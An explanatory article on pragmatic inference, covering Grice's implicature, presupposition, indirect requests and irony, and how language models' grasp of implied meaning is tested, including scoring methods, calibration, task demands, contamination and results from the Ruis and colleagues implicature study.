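# Pragmatic inference in language models: implicature, indirect requests and non-literal meaning

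## What do people mean beyond what they say?

Pragmatic inference is the step from what a speaker's words say to what the speaker means by them. Suppose Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb replies that she has to work. Alan understands that she is not going, though she never said so. People often hint, phrase requests as questions, or say the opposite of what they think. Pragmatics is the branch of linguistics and philosophy that studies how listeners work out what speakers mean. It now also covers language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because people talk to them just as indirectly and expect to be understood.

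Barb did not "say" that she was staying away, in the strict sense that the British philosopher Paul Grice gave the word. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), Grice tied what a speaker says closely to the conventional meaning of the words, once the hearer has settled whom they refer to, at what time, and in which sense the speaker uses an ambiguous phrase. He coined the term *implicature* for something a speaker conveys without saying it, which the listener infers from the words, the context and the assumption that the speaker is cooperating. The distinction has some moral weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, the source of the Barb example, notes that she lies if she has no work to do, but only misleads Alan if she does have to work and knows that she is going to the party anyway. A literal reading includes only what the speaker said, while a pragmatic reading adds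 what the speaker meant.

### The cooperative principle and its maxims

Grice started from the observation that conversation is normally a joint effort with some purpose, however vague. His cooperative principle asks each participant to contribute what that purpose calls for at that point in the exchange. Under it he placed four groups of maxims:

- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose needs, and no more. (Grice had doubts about the second half.)
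- Quality: try to say what is true, so do not say what you believe to be false or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, which includes avoiding obscurity and ambiguity, being brief and keeping things in order.

Grice's maxims also apply outside conversation, which he saw as one kind of rational joint action. He illustrated each maxim with an example from car repair or cooking. A mechanic who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. A cook who needs sugar does not expect to be handed salt, and a cook who is mixing ingredients does not expect to be handed a good book. The maxim of relation is the shortest but raises the most problems. Grice admitted that he found it very hard to say what kinds of relevance there are, or how relevance shifts when people legitimately change the subject.

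Speakers often break the maxims, and the effect depends on how they do it. A speaker who violates a maxim without letting on is likely to mislead. He may instead opt out openly, for example by saying "my lips are sealed". Two maxims may also clash. Someone who answers "Where does C live?" with "Somewhere in the South of France" gives less information than the questioner needs, and the natural explanation is that he does not know the town and will not invent one. Finally, a speaker may flout a maxim, breaking it so blatantly that the hearer must look for a reason. In Grice's example, a teacher's reference for a pupil applying for a philosophy job praises only his English and his regular attendance at tutorials. The teacher knows his pupil and knows that the reader wants more, so the reader infers that the teacher thinks the man is no good at philosophy but would rather not write it down.

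### How a listener gets from gloves to "no"

*Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models interpret everyday sentences, uses an example in which one person asks "Did you leave fingerprints?" and the other replies "I wore gloves", meaning "no". Grice's general pattern for working out an implicature applies here as follows.

1. The speaker has said that he wore gloves. His words contain nothing about fingerprints.
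2. The question called for a yes or a no, so on a literal reading the reply seems to breach the maxim of relation.
3. Nothing suggests that he has stopped cooperating. He has not refused to answer or changed the subject.
4. Gloves cover the fingertips, and covered fingertips leave no prints. The reply becomes relevant on the supposition that he believes he left none.
5. He can expect the questioner to know this about gloves and to see that the supposition is needed.
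6. He has done nothing to stop the questioner from drawing the conclusion, so he intends it, or is at least willing to let it stand. He has implicated that he left no fingerprints.

To draw this inference, the listener needs the meaning of the words, the cooperative principle, the context, some knowledge of the world, and the assumption that all of these are available to both parties. Without the fact about gloves, the argument stops at step 4.

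Hardly anyone goes through these steps consciously. Grice allowed that a listener may grasp an implicature by intuition, as long as an argument could replace the intuition. The derivation is therefore better read as a justification of the listener's interpretation than as a description of how the listener reached it. Later theorists have tried to make the reasoning more exact. The Rational Speech Act model, for example, represents speaker and listener as using probabilities to estimate each other's choices.

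### Two kinds of implicature, and how to cancel one

The "no" in the gloves example depends on the question. If the question had been "Did you dress up for the opera?", the same three words would have meant "yes". Grice called an implicature that arises only in a specific context *particularised*. A *generalised* implicature comes with a form of words unless something in the context blocks it. For example, "Some athletes smoke" normally conveys that not all of them do. This is a scalar implicature, in which using a weaker word implies that a stronger one does not apply. It is usually derived from the maxim of quantity. A speaker who knew that all athletes smoke would have been more informative by saying "all", so presumably not all do.

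That derivation also predicts implicatures that do not exist, as critics have pointed out. "Several athletes smoke" is stronger than "Some athletes smoke", yet saying the second does not suggest that the first is false. Context can change the result as well. If Fred asks Gina whether she knows that all athletes smoke, and she answers "Some athletes smoke", she probably conveys that she does not know about the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these cases as an unsolved problem and suggests that the textbook derivation may look convincing because everybody already knows its conclusion. Grice's maxims explain why a listener looks for a further meaning much better than they explain why the listener settles on a particular one.

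A speaker can take back an implicature but not an entailment, which is something that must be true if the sentence is true. Asked whether he left fingerprints, a burglar might reply "I wore gloves, but I took them off to open the safe." He has withdrawn the implied "no" without contradicting himself, which linguists call cancellation. If he replies "I wore gloves, but I had nothing on my hands all night", he contradicts himself, because wearing gloves entails having something on one's hands. A speaker can likewise cancel the "not all" implied by "some", as in "Some athletes smoke; indeed, all of them do." Context alone can also cancel an implicature, as when everyone present knows that the speaker has no idea about the other athletes.

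### What a speaker takes for granted

Anyone who asks "When did you stop smoking?" assumes that the other person used to smoke. A presupposition is something a speaker takes for granted in this way, and the most widely used explanation of it relies on *common ground*, the background information that the participants in a conversation presume they share. The phrase comes from Grice, and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker built a theory on it. *Common Ground* (Stalnaker, 2002) adopts the simplifying assumption that common ground is common belief, which means that each participant believes something, believes that the others believe it, believes that the others believe that everyone believes it, and so on.

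The regress makes a practical difference. Geurts (2024) contrasts two ways Betty can tell Fred and Barney that she will be in town tomorrow. If she writes to each separately, both men know it, but neither knows that the other does. If she addresses one message to both, the news becomes common ground, and either man can say "Since Betty is coming, let's book a table" without explaining himself. On Stalnaker's view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) summarises it, a sentence's presupposition is a condition that a speaker would normally expect to find in the common ground when uttering it. Speakers sometimes presuppose things that aren't in the common ground, either by mistake or by pretending that they are. A hearer may then accept the missing information without comment, which theorists call accommodation, or may object, for example by replying that he never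 smoked when asked whether he has stopped.

We can recognise a presupposition because it usually remains when a sentence is negated or turned into a question. "Ann stopped smoking" entails that Ann does not smoke now, while "Ann did not stop smoking" and "Did Ann stop smoking?" do not. But a speaker who uses any of the three takes it for granted that she used to smoke. The table compares the typical behaviour of presuppositions with that of entailments and implicatures.

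| Inference | Example | Does it survive negation and questioning? | Can the speaker cancel it after a plain statement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | "Ann stopped smoking": she does not smoke now | No | No |
| Presupposition | "Ann stopped smoking": she used to smoke | Yes | No |
| Implicature | "Some students passed": not all of them did | No | Yes |

The "yes" for presuppositions has exceptions. "Ann didn't stop smoking; she never smoked in the first place" is odd but intelligible, and much of the research since the 1970s concerns when a presupposition survives inside a larger sentence.

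### Indirect requests and irony

A speech act is something a person does by speaking, such as asserting, asking or promising. In an indirect speech act, the speaker performs one of these acts by performing another. "Could you close the door?" is phrased as a question about ability, but a hearer who answers "Yes" and stays seated has missed the request, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* observes. In 1975 the philosopher John Searle described how a hearer could infer such a request. Indirect requests in a standard form, such as "Can you open the window?", are *conventionally indirect*. A hint such as "The air feels stuffy" is *non-conventionally indirect*, since the hearer must use the context to recognize it as a request.

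An ironic speaker says something he plainly does not believe. Grice imagined a man whose close friend has betrayed his secret to a business rival, and who says to people who know about it, "X is a fine friend." He is openly flouting the maxim of quality, so his audience looks for a related proposition that he could believe, and the nearest one is the opposite. This account has the same gap as the one for "some". The audience can tell from an obvious falsehood that the speaker means something else, but not what he means, and Grice explained metaphor by the same kind of flouting. He later added that an ironic speaker also pretends to mean what he says, which captures some of the mockery that "he means the opposite" leaves out.

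### A rival account: relevance theory

Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson proposed to replace all of Grice's maxims with a single notion of relevance. An utterance is more relevant the more it improves the hearer's knowledge, and less relevant the more effort it takes to process. A doctor who can truthfully say either "You are ill" or "You have the flu" should say the second, which tells the patient more for about the same effort. The theory holds that every utterance entitles the hearer to presume that it is worth processing and that it is the most relevant one the speaker was able and willing to produce. The hearer takes the path of least effort and stops at the first interpretation that meets this expectation. For "I wore gloves", that is the interpretation that answers the question. Relevance theory therefore describes the process of understanding, about which Grice said little. But nobody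 has a unit for mental effort or a way of counting improvements in knowledge, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out and Sperber and Wilson concede. Critics therefore object that this theory, too, can explain an implicature only once we already know what it is.

### What a language model is

A language model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. It takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one). To write, a program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

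Developers set a model's parameters in stages. In *pretraining*, they run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust it to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. This produces a base model, which continues text rather than necessarily answering it. Given "Can you open the window?", a base model may produce the next line of a novel or another question from a phrasebook. *Instruction tuning* is further training on examples of instructions and good responses, after which the model tends to reply to requests. In *preference training*, people or other models compare responses to the same prompt, and developers adjust the model to make the preferred kind more probable. Many developers add a round of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own attempts at a task and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable. The tasks include, for instance,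 mathematics problems with answers that a program can check.

Each stage of training could affect how a model handles implied meaning. Pretraining supplies millions of examples, because novels and forums are full of indirect answers, while the later stages favour responses that give people what they wanted. To find out which stage a behaviour comes from, researchers such as Kou and colleagues test copies of the same model saved after successive stages.

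*Thinking* is the reasoning text that some models write before they answer. It can change the answer because each new token depends on all the text before it, including this reasoning. Users can often control thinking with an on/off switch, a cap on the number of tokens or an effort level. A researcher can therefore keep the model's weights fixed, vary only the amount of thinking, and see whether the answers move from the literal to the pragmatic reading or back. A "reading" here is the interpretation that fits the model's answer, whether or not the model grasps meaning as a person does.

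### Meaning, task and action

Suppose someone says "It's freezing in here" to a home assistant that runs on a language model and controls an electric heater. The remark is a hint, meant as a request to turn the heater on. Working out that request from the remark is pragmatic inference in Grice's sense.

Suppose a coat is lying across the heater. The speaker dropped it there and forgot it, but the assistant can see it through its camera. A good response must deal with the coat first, but analyzing the speaker's meaning won't reveal this, because she wasn't thinking about the coat. On Grice's definition, a speaker implicates only what she expects the hearer to be able to work out as part of her meaning. She would certainly agree, if asked, that the coat should come off first, but that requirement comes from the task, since a heater can burn cloth. An *unstated constraint* is a condition that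 a good response must meet although the instruction doesn't mention it. Unstated constraints include both conditions the speaker never considered, like this one, and obvious ones that she meant but left for the hearer to fill in.

Understanding either one does not guarantee acting on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Grice held in his later work on meaning that a person who makes a request intends the hearer to form an intention to do something, with the further aim that the hearer actually does it. In machines, as in people, one can happen without the other. When questioned, an assistant may correctly answer that the speaker wanted heat and that coats burn, and still switch the heater on.

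## How is a model's grasp of implied meaning tested?

Most tests of pragmatic inference give a model a short text, ask what somebody meant, and compare the answer with a stored one. *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 57 papers published up to the end of 2024 on datasets for testing pragmatics. It describes multiple choice as a common way of testing large language models, and implicature as a recurring theme. Other datasets deal with speech acts, politeness, the structure of longer texts, or words such as "here" and "now". Each dataset typically covers one or a few phenomena, and most scoring is automatic. Only 11 of the 57 papers include a language other than English.

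A *constructed item* is a question written for the test, while a *dialogue-derived item* comes from existing dialogue such as a television script. Constructed items are often based on linguistic theory. Ma and colleagues describe one team that listed pairs such as "some" and "all" and had GPT-4 generate sentences around them. This method isolates a single inference, but the sentences it produces are tidy and have one planned answer.

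### Four formats

The simplest format is the binary choice, which Ruis and colleagues used in 2023 to test indirect replies. The model reads "Did you leave fingerprints?" and "I wore gloves", and must decide whether the reply means yes or no. The answers are easy to grade, but guessing gets half the items right, and even a correct "no" doesn't show that the model used the question, since it may only associate gloves with the absence of fingerprints. A tester can check by keeping the reply and changing the question to "Did you dress up for the opera?", which makes "yes" the right answer. A model that relies on the association will get one of the two wrong.

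Multiple choice can show more, provided that the test's authors label the wrong answers by type. For the gloves, the options might be:

- He left no fingerprints. (the pragmatic reading)
- He had gloves on his hands. (literal)
- He is hinting that somebody else left the fingerprints. (non-literal, but wrong)
- The police keep fingerprints on file. (associative, on the same topic only)

Hu, Floyd and colleagues used multiple-choice questions in their 2023 comparison of seven pragmatic phenomena. A model's wrong answers in this format can show how it fails, because repeatedly choosing the literal option is a different problem from choosing whatever shares a topic with the question. But the correct reading is among the options, so the model only has to recognise it.

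A model can sometimes answer a multiple-choice question without seeing the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. It reached 83% on the second version of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions with two options per question, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge where guessing gives 10%. These figures show how much the options reveal about the answer, but not that a model uses this information when it can also see the question. Neither test concerns pragmatics, but a pragmatics question that offers one sensible interpretation and three silly ones has the same weakness.

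In an inference pair, the model reads one sentence and decides whether a second follows from it. The format comes from *natural language inference*, an established task with three possible answers: the second sentence is true given the first, false given the first, or undetermined. Researchers can use it to test one kind of inference on thousands of sentences. However, "follows" can mean either that the first sentence logically entails the second or that a listener would normally infer it. "Some athletes smoke" does not entail "Not all athletes smoke", so a logician should answer "undetermined", while an ordinary listener may well answer "true". A model that answers "undetermined" may handle the implicature well in conversation and have treated the question as one about logic.

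Free-response tests are closest to ordinary use. The model explains in its own words what the speaker meant, without being shown the right reading, and a person or another model grades the explanation. Free-form answers are harder to grade. For example, if the speaker meant that a man left no fingerprints, the grader must decide whether "He was being careful" shows that the model understood this.

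Model graders do much better when they have a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues tested several scoring methods on hard mathematics problems, where a program can verify a model's free answers. They used Scott's π to measure agreement with the program's verdicts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The large model DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.72 when grading without a reference and 0.98 when only checking whether answers matched one. A matcher with 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. Ordinary multiple choice reached only 0.26, mostly because models got credit for problems they could not solve without the options. Matching against a reference is easier in mathematics than in pragmatics, because correct answers to the same problem are usually equivalent, while good explanations of a hint may differ.

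### One reply, scored three ways

Besides choosing a test's format, a researcher has to choose among several ways to extract an answer from the model. The gloves exchange, for example, could be a yes/no item.

*Log-likelihood scoring* treats the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer, rather than letting the model write freely. The researcher gives the model the exchange, adds "The reply means", and reads off the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word. If these were 8% and 6% (invented numbers), the model's answer would be "yes", which is wrong.

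But perhaps this model gives "yes" a high probability after almost any text of this shape. To find out, the researcher enters a neutral prompt, with the same layout but no real question or reply, and subtracts:

score(answer) = log p(answer given item) − log p(answer given neutral prompt)

| Answer | Probability given the item | Probability given the neutral prompt | Calibrated score (natural log) |
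|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 8% | 10% | −0.22 |
| No | 6% | 3% | +0.69 |

The exchange made "yes" slightly less likely and doubled the probability of "no", so the corrected answer is "no". This correction, called *calibration*, removes the advantage an answer has regardless of the item.

In a written-choice test, the researcher labels the options, for example "A) yes" and "B) no", and the model writes its answer. The model can write out reasoning before it answers, which plain log-likelihood scoring does not allow. But it must also follow the instruction and match the right meaning to the right letter, and it may tend to write "A" whatever the options are. Running the item again with the options swapped exposes this tendency.

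In a free-response test, the researcher asks the model what the speaker meant. The model might write "He's telling you he didn't leave any", which a grader can match to "no". It might also write "He took precautions, though gloves can tear", which is sensible but which a yes/no test can't record. A model can therefore fail an item under one method and pass it under another.

### What calibration repairs

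Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) proposed this form of the correction in *Surface Form Competition* and explained why longer answers need it too. In their example, the question is what a person who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". A language model spreads its probability over every possible wording, so "bathtub" takes up much of the probability for the right idea even though it is not an option. The unusual phrase "whirlpool bath" can then score lower than a wrong but more common word such as "puddle". Dividing the answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral text compensates for its rarity, and taking logarithms turns the division into the subtraction above.

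Calibration raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, from 33.2% to 58.0%. On the yes/no questions of BoolQ, it raised that model's accuracy only from 62.5% to 64.0%, and it lowered a smaller GPT-3 model's accuracy from 58.5% to 53.5%. Researchers who test yes/no implicatures therefore can't assume that calibrated scores are better, and should report both calibrated and uncalibrated scores.

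The choice of neutral prompt also matters. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) used a dummy input without content to estimate a model's bias, which may come from common words, the most frequent answer among the prompt's worked examples, or the last example. *Batch Calibration* (2023) showed that this can backfire with pairs of sentences, the format used in inference tests. If "N/A" replaces both sentences, the model may judge that the second follows from the first because they are identical. The neutral prompt then favours "follows", and subtracting its score pushes the result away from that answer.

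### How much the scoring method changes the result

Tsvilodub, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Predictions from language models for multiple-choice tasks are not robust*, tested the scoring methods on pragmatic items directly. They took the material of Hu, Floyd and colleagues, with 20 to 40 items for each of seven phenomena, including irony, indirect speech and metaphor. They ran it on four models: GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, its predecessor text-davinci-002, LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters and Flan-T5-XL with 3 billion. For each model they compared five ways of getting an answer:

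- free writing of up to 50 tokens, which they graded by hand;
- string scoring, which compares the probabilities of the full answer texts and which they ran with and without corrections for length and prior probability;
- label scoring, which shows all the options and compares the probabilities of their labels;
- ratings of each option on a five-point scale;
- similarity between the numerical representations, or *embeddings*, of the item and of each option.

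No method was best in every case. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct was most accurate with free writing and did better with string scoring than with label scoring, while the other three models did best with label scoring. For text-davinci-002, the best method varied by phenomenon among free writing, string scoring and label scoring. Ratings required more computation without any clear benefit, and embedding similarity generally did worse. A team that tries several methods and publishes the best one can therefore make a model appear better at understanding irony without changing the model. These models are now old, and the choice of method seemed to matter less for the stronger ones, so the size of the effect may be different for current systems.

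Cho (2026), in *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a similar instability in scalar implicature. The test has 6,000 items, made by putting 60 word pairs, such as "good" and "excellent", into 100 sentences each. One method compared the probabilities of "The movie is not excellent" and "The movie is excellent" as continuations of "The movie is good". The others asked the model what it could conclude, using three different wordings. The models were small versions of Flan-T5 and Qwen2, with at most 7 billion parameters. Accuracy was lower for continuations than for questions in nearly all conditions, and results from the two approaches correlated weakly, typically at 0.10 to 0.25. Part of the gap may be due to length rather than implicature, because the pragmatic continuation always contains an extra "not" and longer strings tend to have lower probabilities.

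The highest scores in Cho's study are the least trustworthy. Some Qwen2 models came close to 100% when they had to choose between the pragmatic and literal interpretations. The pragmatic interpretation was option 1 and the literal one option 2, and Cho doesn't mention swapping the order, so a model that always chose "1" would get a perfect score. Several Qwen2 models did give nearly the same answer for all 60 pairs, although people infer "not all" from "some" far more readily than "not hot" from "warm".

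### Tasks that hide ability in small models

A question can be hard for reasons unrelated to the ability it is meant to test. Infants of six to nine months look at an object when they hear its name, long before they can say it, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Hu and Frank (2024) call such extra difficulties *task demands*. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, they asked whether these demands hurt weaker models more than stronger ones.

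They tested 13 base models from five families, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. On two reasoning tasks, they compared having the model write the answer with scoring fixed options by log-likelihood. On word prediction and grammaticality, they compared asking the model for a judgement with reading it from the model's probabilities. For grammaticality, they either asked which of two sentences was more grammatical, presenting the pair in both orders, or checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability.

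Models generally scored lower with the more demanding method, and the gap shrank as models grew. The interaction between size and method was statistically significant for analogical reasoning (p = 0.009), grammaticality (p = 0.046) and word prediction (p = 0.005), but not for puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. The Pythia family did not fit the pattern on analogies. Training had a similar effect to size. In tests at ten points during the training of one 7-billion-parameter model, the less demanding method revealed ability earlier for both analogies and word prediction.

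None of the four tasks is pragmatic, so the study does not show how large the gap is for implicature. It is still a reason to distrust graphs in which pragmatic ability appears at a certain model size. The smaller models may have been unable to make the inference, or they may have been unable to handle a question with four lettered options. Tsvilodub and colleagues observed that method mattered more for their weaker models, which fits the second explanation.

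Hu and Frank treat writing an answer as the harder test, yet GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct did best when it wrote freely. This is probably because it had further training in writing responses, while Hu and Frank tested base models. Fixed options can therefore let a small base model show an answer it cannot yet express, but they can also overstate the ability of a modern chat model that could not have produced the answer alone. When Chandak and colleagues removed the options from the questions they kept from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, accuracy fell by over 20% across models.

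### Chance, people and disputed answers

Hu, Floyd and colleagues use test items with two, four or five options, so guessing gives an average score of 50%, 25% or 20%. A raw score of 60% is therefore 20% of the way from guessing to a perfect score with two options, 47% with four and 50% with five. Scores on short tests are also noisier. Someone who answers 20 two-option items by tossing a coin will get 14 or more right about 6% of the time.

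Human performance is the usual upper benchmark. In the study by Tsvilodub and colleagues, people did consistently well across the seven phenomena, and no combination of model and scoring method beat them on all seven. But how a question is asked also changes people's answers, so a fair comparison gives people and models the same format. The number of questions people answered and who those people were also matter. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 people on 153 questions about a range of cognitive functions. Pragmatic reasoning was only one of these, so each person probably saw about a dozen pragmatic items. Across all the functions, high-school students averaged 62.7 out of 100 and engineers 66.7.

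People disagree about what some sentences imply, which is a harder problem for testing. If a friend says "The coffee is warm", some listeners conclude that it isn't hot and others don't. Cho's scoring nevertheless counts the pragmatic answer as correct for every pair, so a model can reach 100% only by drawing the inference more uniformly than people do. Tsvilodub and colleagues instead compared models with the distribution of human answers by calculating how probable the human choices were under each model's predictions. In their data, this measure largely rose and fell with accuracy, but the two could diverge on items where people split 60 to 40.

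Researchers can also discard disputed items. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that both of their human graders considered specific enough to answer without multiple-choice options and that had a single right answer, which removed more than half of the questions. Filtering a pragmatics test this way would make grading more reliable, but it would also make the test less like conversation, where speakers often make their hints deniable on purpose.

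### Items the model may have seen

A model's training data may include a test item and its answer. Pragmatic tests are particularly prone to this *contamination* because most of the datasets Ma and colleagues surveyed build on earlier ones. An item published years ago can reappear in a new benchmark after several generations of models have trained on web pages that contain it.

Hu and Frank had this problem with their own tasks, some of which were public before the training cutoff of every model they tested. They argued that contamination mattered little for them because they were comparing two methods and had no strong reason to expect it to help one more than the other. This defence doesn't work for measuring how well a model understands implicature, because contamination inflates the score itself. Contamination could also skew a comparison between methods, since a model that has memorised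 "the answer is B" would gain more on multiple choice than on free response.

Using new sentences only partly prevents a model from relying on what it saw in training. Cho had GPT-4o write new sentences around each pair of words, so a model has probably not seen most of them before. But "some" and "all" have been the standard example in linguistics since the 1970s, and a model can learn from textbooks that "some" implies "not all" without inferring anything about a speaker.

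## Do models understand indirect replies, and what do size and instruction tuning add?

Much of what researchers believe about how training affects models' understanding of implied meaning comes from one set of yes/no questions. In *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022) used these questions to test whether language models could tell what an indirect reply meant. They posted the study in October 2022 and later extended it to ChatGPT and GPT-4. They concluded that even very large models did little better than guessing after pretraining alone, and that a particular kind of instruction tuning produced most of the improvement. Later work has supported the finding about instruction tuning better than the one about pretraining.

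### Six hundred questions and replies

The items come from a collection that Elizabeth Jasmi George and Radhika Mamidi published in 2020. Each consists of a question, a reply and the implied answer. For example, "Want to stay for a nightcap?" gets the reply "I've gotta get up early", which means no. Ruis and colleagues could use 718 of these as yes/no items. They drew 600 at random for the test and kept the other 118 to draw worked examples from. The set is now called LUDWIG.

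Researchers disagree about how natural these exchanges are. Ruis and colleagues call the implicatures naturally occurring and consider this an advantage over earlier tests. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition* (2026), which reuses some of the George and Mamidi material, classifies it as synthetic. An item is usually two short lines, with no setting and no history between the speakers.

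The researchers used log-likelihood scoring. They put each exchange into a short text that ends in "yes" or "no", for example:

Esther asked "Did you leave fingerprints?" and Juan responded "I wore gloves", which means no.

A model got an item right if it gave the correct last word a higher probability than the incorrect one. This method is lenient, because the correct word need not be the model's first choice. But the researchers didn't calibrate the main scores, so a model's bias towards "yes" affects its probabilities on every item. They had ChatGPT and GPT-4 write "yes" or "no" instead, because OpenAI did not give them access to those models' probabilities.

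They put every item into six prompt templates and averaged the results. Three templates were sentences like the one above, and three set out the question, the reply and the meaning on labelled lines. They also varied the number of worked examples in the prompt, from none (*zero-shot*) to between one and thirty (*few-shot*).

Given only the questions, GPT-4 scored 49% zero-shot, so the questions don't reveal the answers. Given only the replies, it scored 63%, because some replies, such as "Let's hope so", are clear on their own. The researchers also gave one OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, the text with each of the two endings, labelled A and B, and asked which version was coherent. Its accuracy fell from 71% to 59%, and with five worked examples it fell from 80% to 64%. Hu and Frank later described this kind of task demand, which here lowered the score of one of the strongest models in the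 study.

### How well people do

Twenty native English speakers answered 150 items each, so each item had five human answers. They agreed with the stored answer 86.2% of the time on average, and individual rates ranged from 82% to 92%.

Some of their apparent errors were due to mistakes in the answer key. On 30 of the 600 items, at most one of the five people agreed with the key, and the researchers judged 18 of those items to be wrongly labelled. For example, the key gave "no" as the meaning of "I'm drowning in work" in reply to "Are you busy?" At least three of the five people agreed with the key on 530 items. A model that always gave the majority's answer would therefore score about 88%, which is a more sensible target than 100%.

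The researchers kept ambiguous items in their test so they could compare how people and models handle ambiguity. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, already included a 492-item version of the same data with the ambiguous items removed. The human volunteers scored 93% on the items the two tests share and 72% on the 189 that appear only in the researchers' larger test.

### Four ways to train a model

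The study sorted its models into four groups.

- Base models had only pretraining. They included GPT-3, OPT, BLOOM and the base models of the company Cohere, with up to 176 billion parameters.
- Dialogue-tuned models had further training on conversations. The only family here was BlenderBot.
- Benchmark-level instruction-tuned models were T0 and Flan-T5.
- Example-level instruction-tuned models were Cohere's "command" models and several from OpenAI, including ChatGPT and GPT-4.

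The last two groups differ in how many instructions the training data contains. In benchmark-level tuning, annotators write one instruction for an entire dataset. For example, the model might see "Is this review positive or negative?" with every one of ten thousand film reviews. In example-level tuning, each example has its own instruction, so the model might have to shorten a letter in one example and explain a joke in the next.

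The table shows average accuracy over the six templates for the strongest model of each family, leaving out a few older or weaker base models.

| Group | Model | Zero-shot | One example | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | OPT, 13 billion | 61.0% | 60.6% | 67.4% |
| Base | Cohere, 52 billion | 58.5% | 63.0% | 65.1% |
| Base | GPT-3, 175 billion | 57.7% | 65.7% | 68.7% |
| Base | BLOOM, 176 billion | 54.2% | 61.1% | 65.4% |
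| Dialogue | BlenderBot, 2.7 billion | 53.4% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Benchmark-level | T0, 11 billion | 55.6% | 47.8% | 47.0% |
| Benchmark-level | Flan-T5, 11 billion | 60.8% | 57.4% | 61.7% |
| Example-level | Cohere-command, 52 billion | 60.2% | 72.8% | 75.4% |
| Example-level | text-davinci-001 | 72.3% | 72.7% | 74.5% |
| Example-level | text-davinci-002 | 70.6% | 75.6% | 79.6% |
| Example-level | text-davinci-003 | 71.2% | 74.3% | 79.7% |
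| Example-level | ChatGPT | 72.1% | 75.1% | 73.9% |
| Example-level | GPT-4 | 81.8% | 82.3% | 82.0% |

With one or five examples, every model in the example-level group beat every model in the other three. GPT-4 came within about four points of the human average and reached it when it wrote out its reasoning first.

Cohere-command was unusual in doing no better than a base model zero-shot and then gaining almost 13 points from a single worked example. One example is unlikely to teach a model what people imply, so Ruis and colleagues suspected that it only showed the model what kind of answer to give. They tested this by attaching random answers to the worked examples. Cohere-command still scored 72.0% with one example and 73.5% with five. The accuracy of the base model it came from dropped from 65.1% to 60.5% with five examples, so a base model seems to use the content of the examples as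 well as their form.

The lowest scores probably don't measure pragmatic ability. With five examples, the 3-billion-parameter T0 scored 23.9% on generalised implicatures and 55.7% on particularised ones, while BlenderBot scored 76.1% and 44.3%. The two models' scores add up to 100% in both categories, and so do their scores on idioms, rhetorical questions and items that need world knowledge. The models apparently gave opposite answers to practically every item, as they would if one were always biased towards "yes" and the other towards "no". Calibration might have corrected this bias. Without it, a score near 50% doesn't show whether a model is unable to interpret the reply or is biased towards one answer.

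### What size added

Among the base models, size had little effect on zero-shot accuracy. GPT-3 scored 51.5% with about 350 million parameters and 57.2% with 175 billion, and its 1.3-billion version scored slightly higher than the largest. OPT peaked at around 61% and fell to 55.3% at 175 billion. Larger base models gained more from worked examples. With five examples, GPT-3 scored 55.7% at the smallest size and 68.7% at the largest.

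Zero-shot scores rose with model size in OpenAI's text-001 series, which had example-level tuning. From smallest to largest, the four models scored 56.5%, 64.5%, 69.0% and 72.3%. OpenAI published the order of their sizes but not the sizes themselves.

Ruis and colleagues extended two of the five-example curves in a straight line to the human average, and estimated that GPT-3 would reach it at 642 billion parameters and Cohere-command at 125 billion. These estimates deserve little weight as evidence of what size can do, because each line runs through only two points and the results depend heavily on the assumption that every extra billion parameters brings the same gain. Researchers more often assume that each tenfold increase brings the same gain. On that assumption, the same four scores imply that Cohere-command would need about 1.6 trillion parameters, and GPT-3 more than a quadrillion.

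### Replies that depend on the context

The researchers sorted 217 of the 600 items into types by hand. The table compares GPT-4's zero-shot accuracy on each type with the human average.

| Type | Example | Items | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised | "You know all these people?" "Some." (no) | 47 | 89.9% | 92.2% |
| World knowledge | "Did you leave fingerprints?" "I wore gloves." (no) | 23 | 92.0% | 93.0% |
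| Idiom | "Would he fire me?" "He's all bark and no bite." (no) | 42 | 90.9% | 92.7% |
| Rhetorical question | "Can you drive that far?" "Can fish swim?" (yes) | 11 | 84.8% | 92.7% |
| Particularised | "Want to stay for a nightcap?" "I've gotta get up early." (no) | 94 | 71.6% | 83.2% |

The researchers use "particularised" more narrowly than Grice did. He would have included the gloves reply, since it means "no" only in answer to that question, but they classed it as world knowledge. Their particularised items require the listener to supply some other piece of context, for instance that people who must get up early avoid late drinks.

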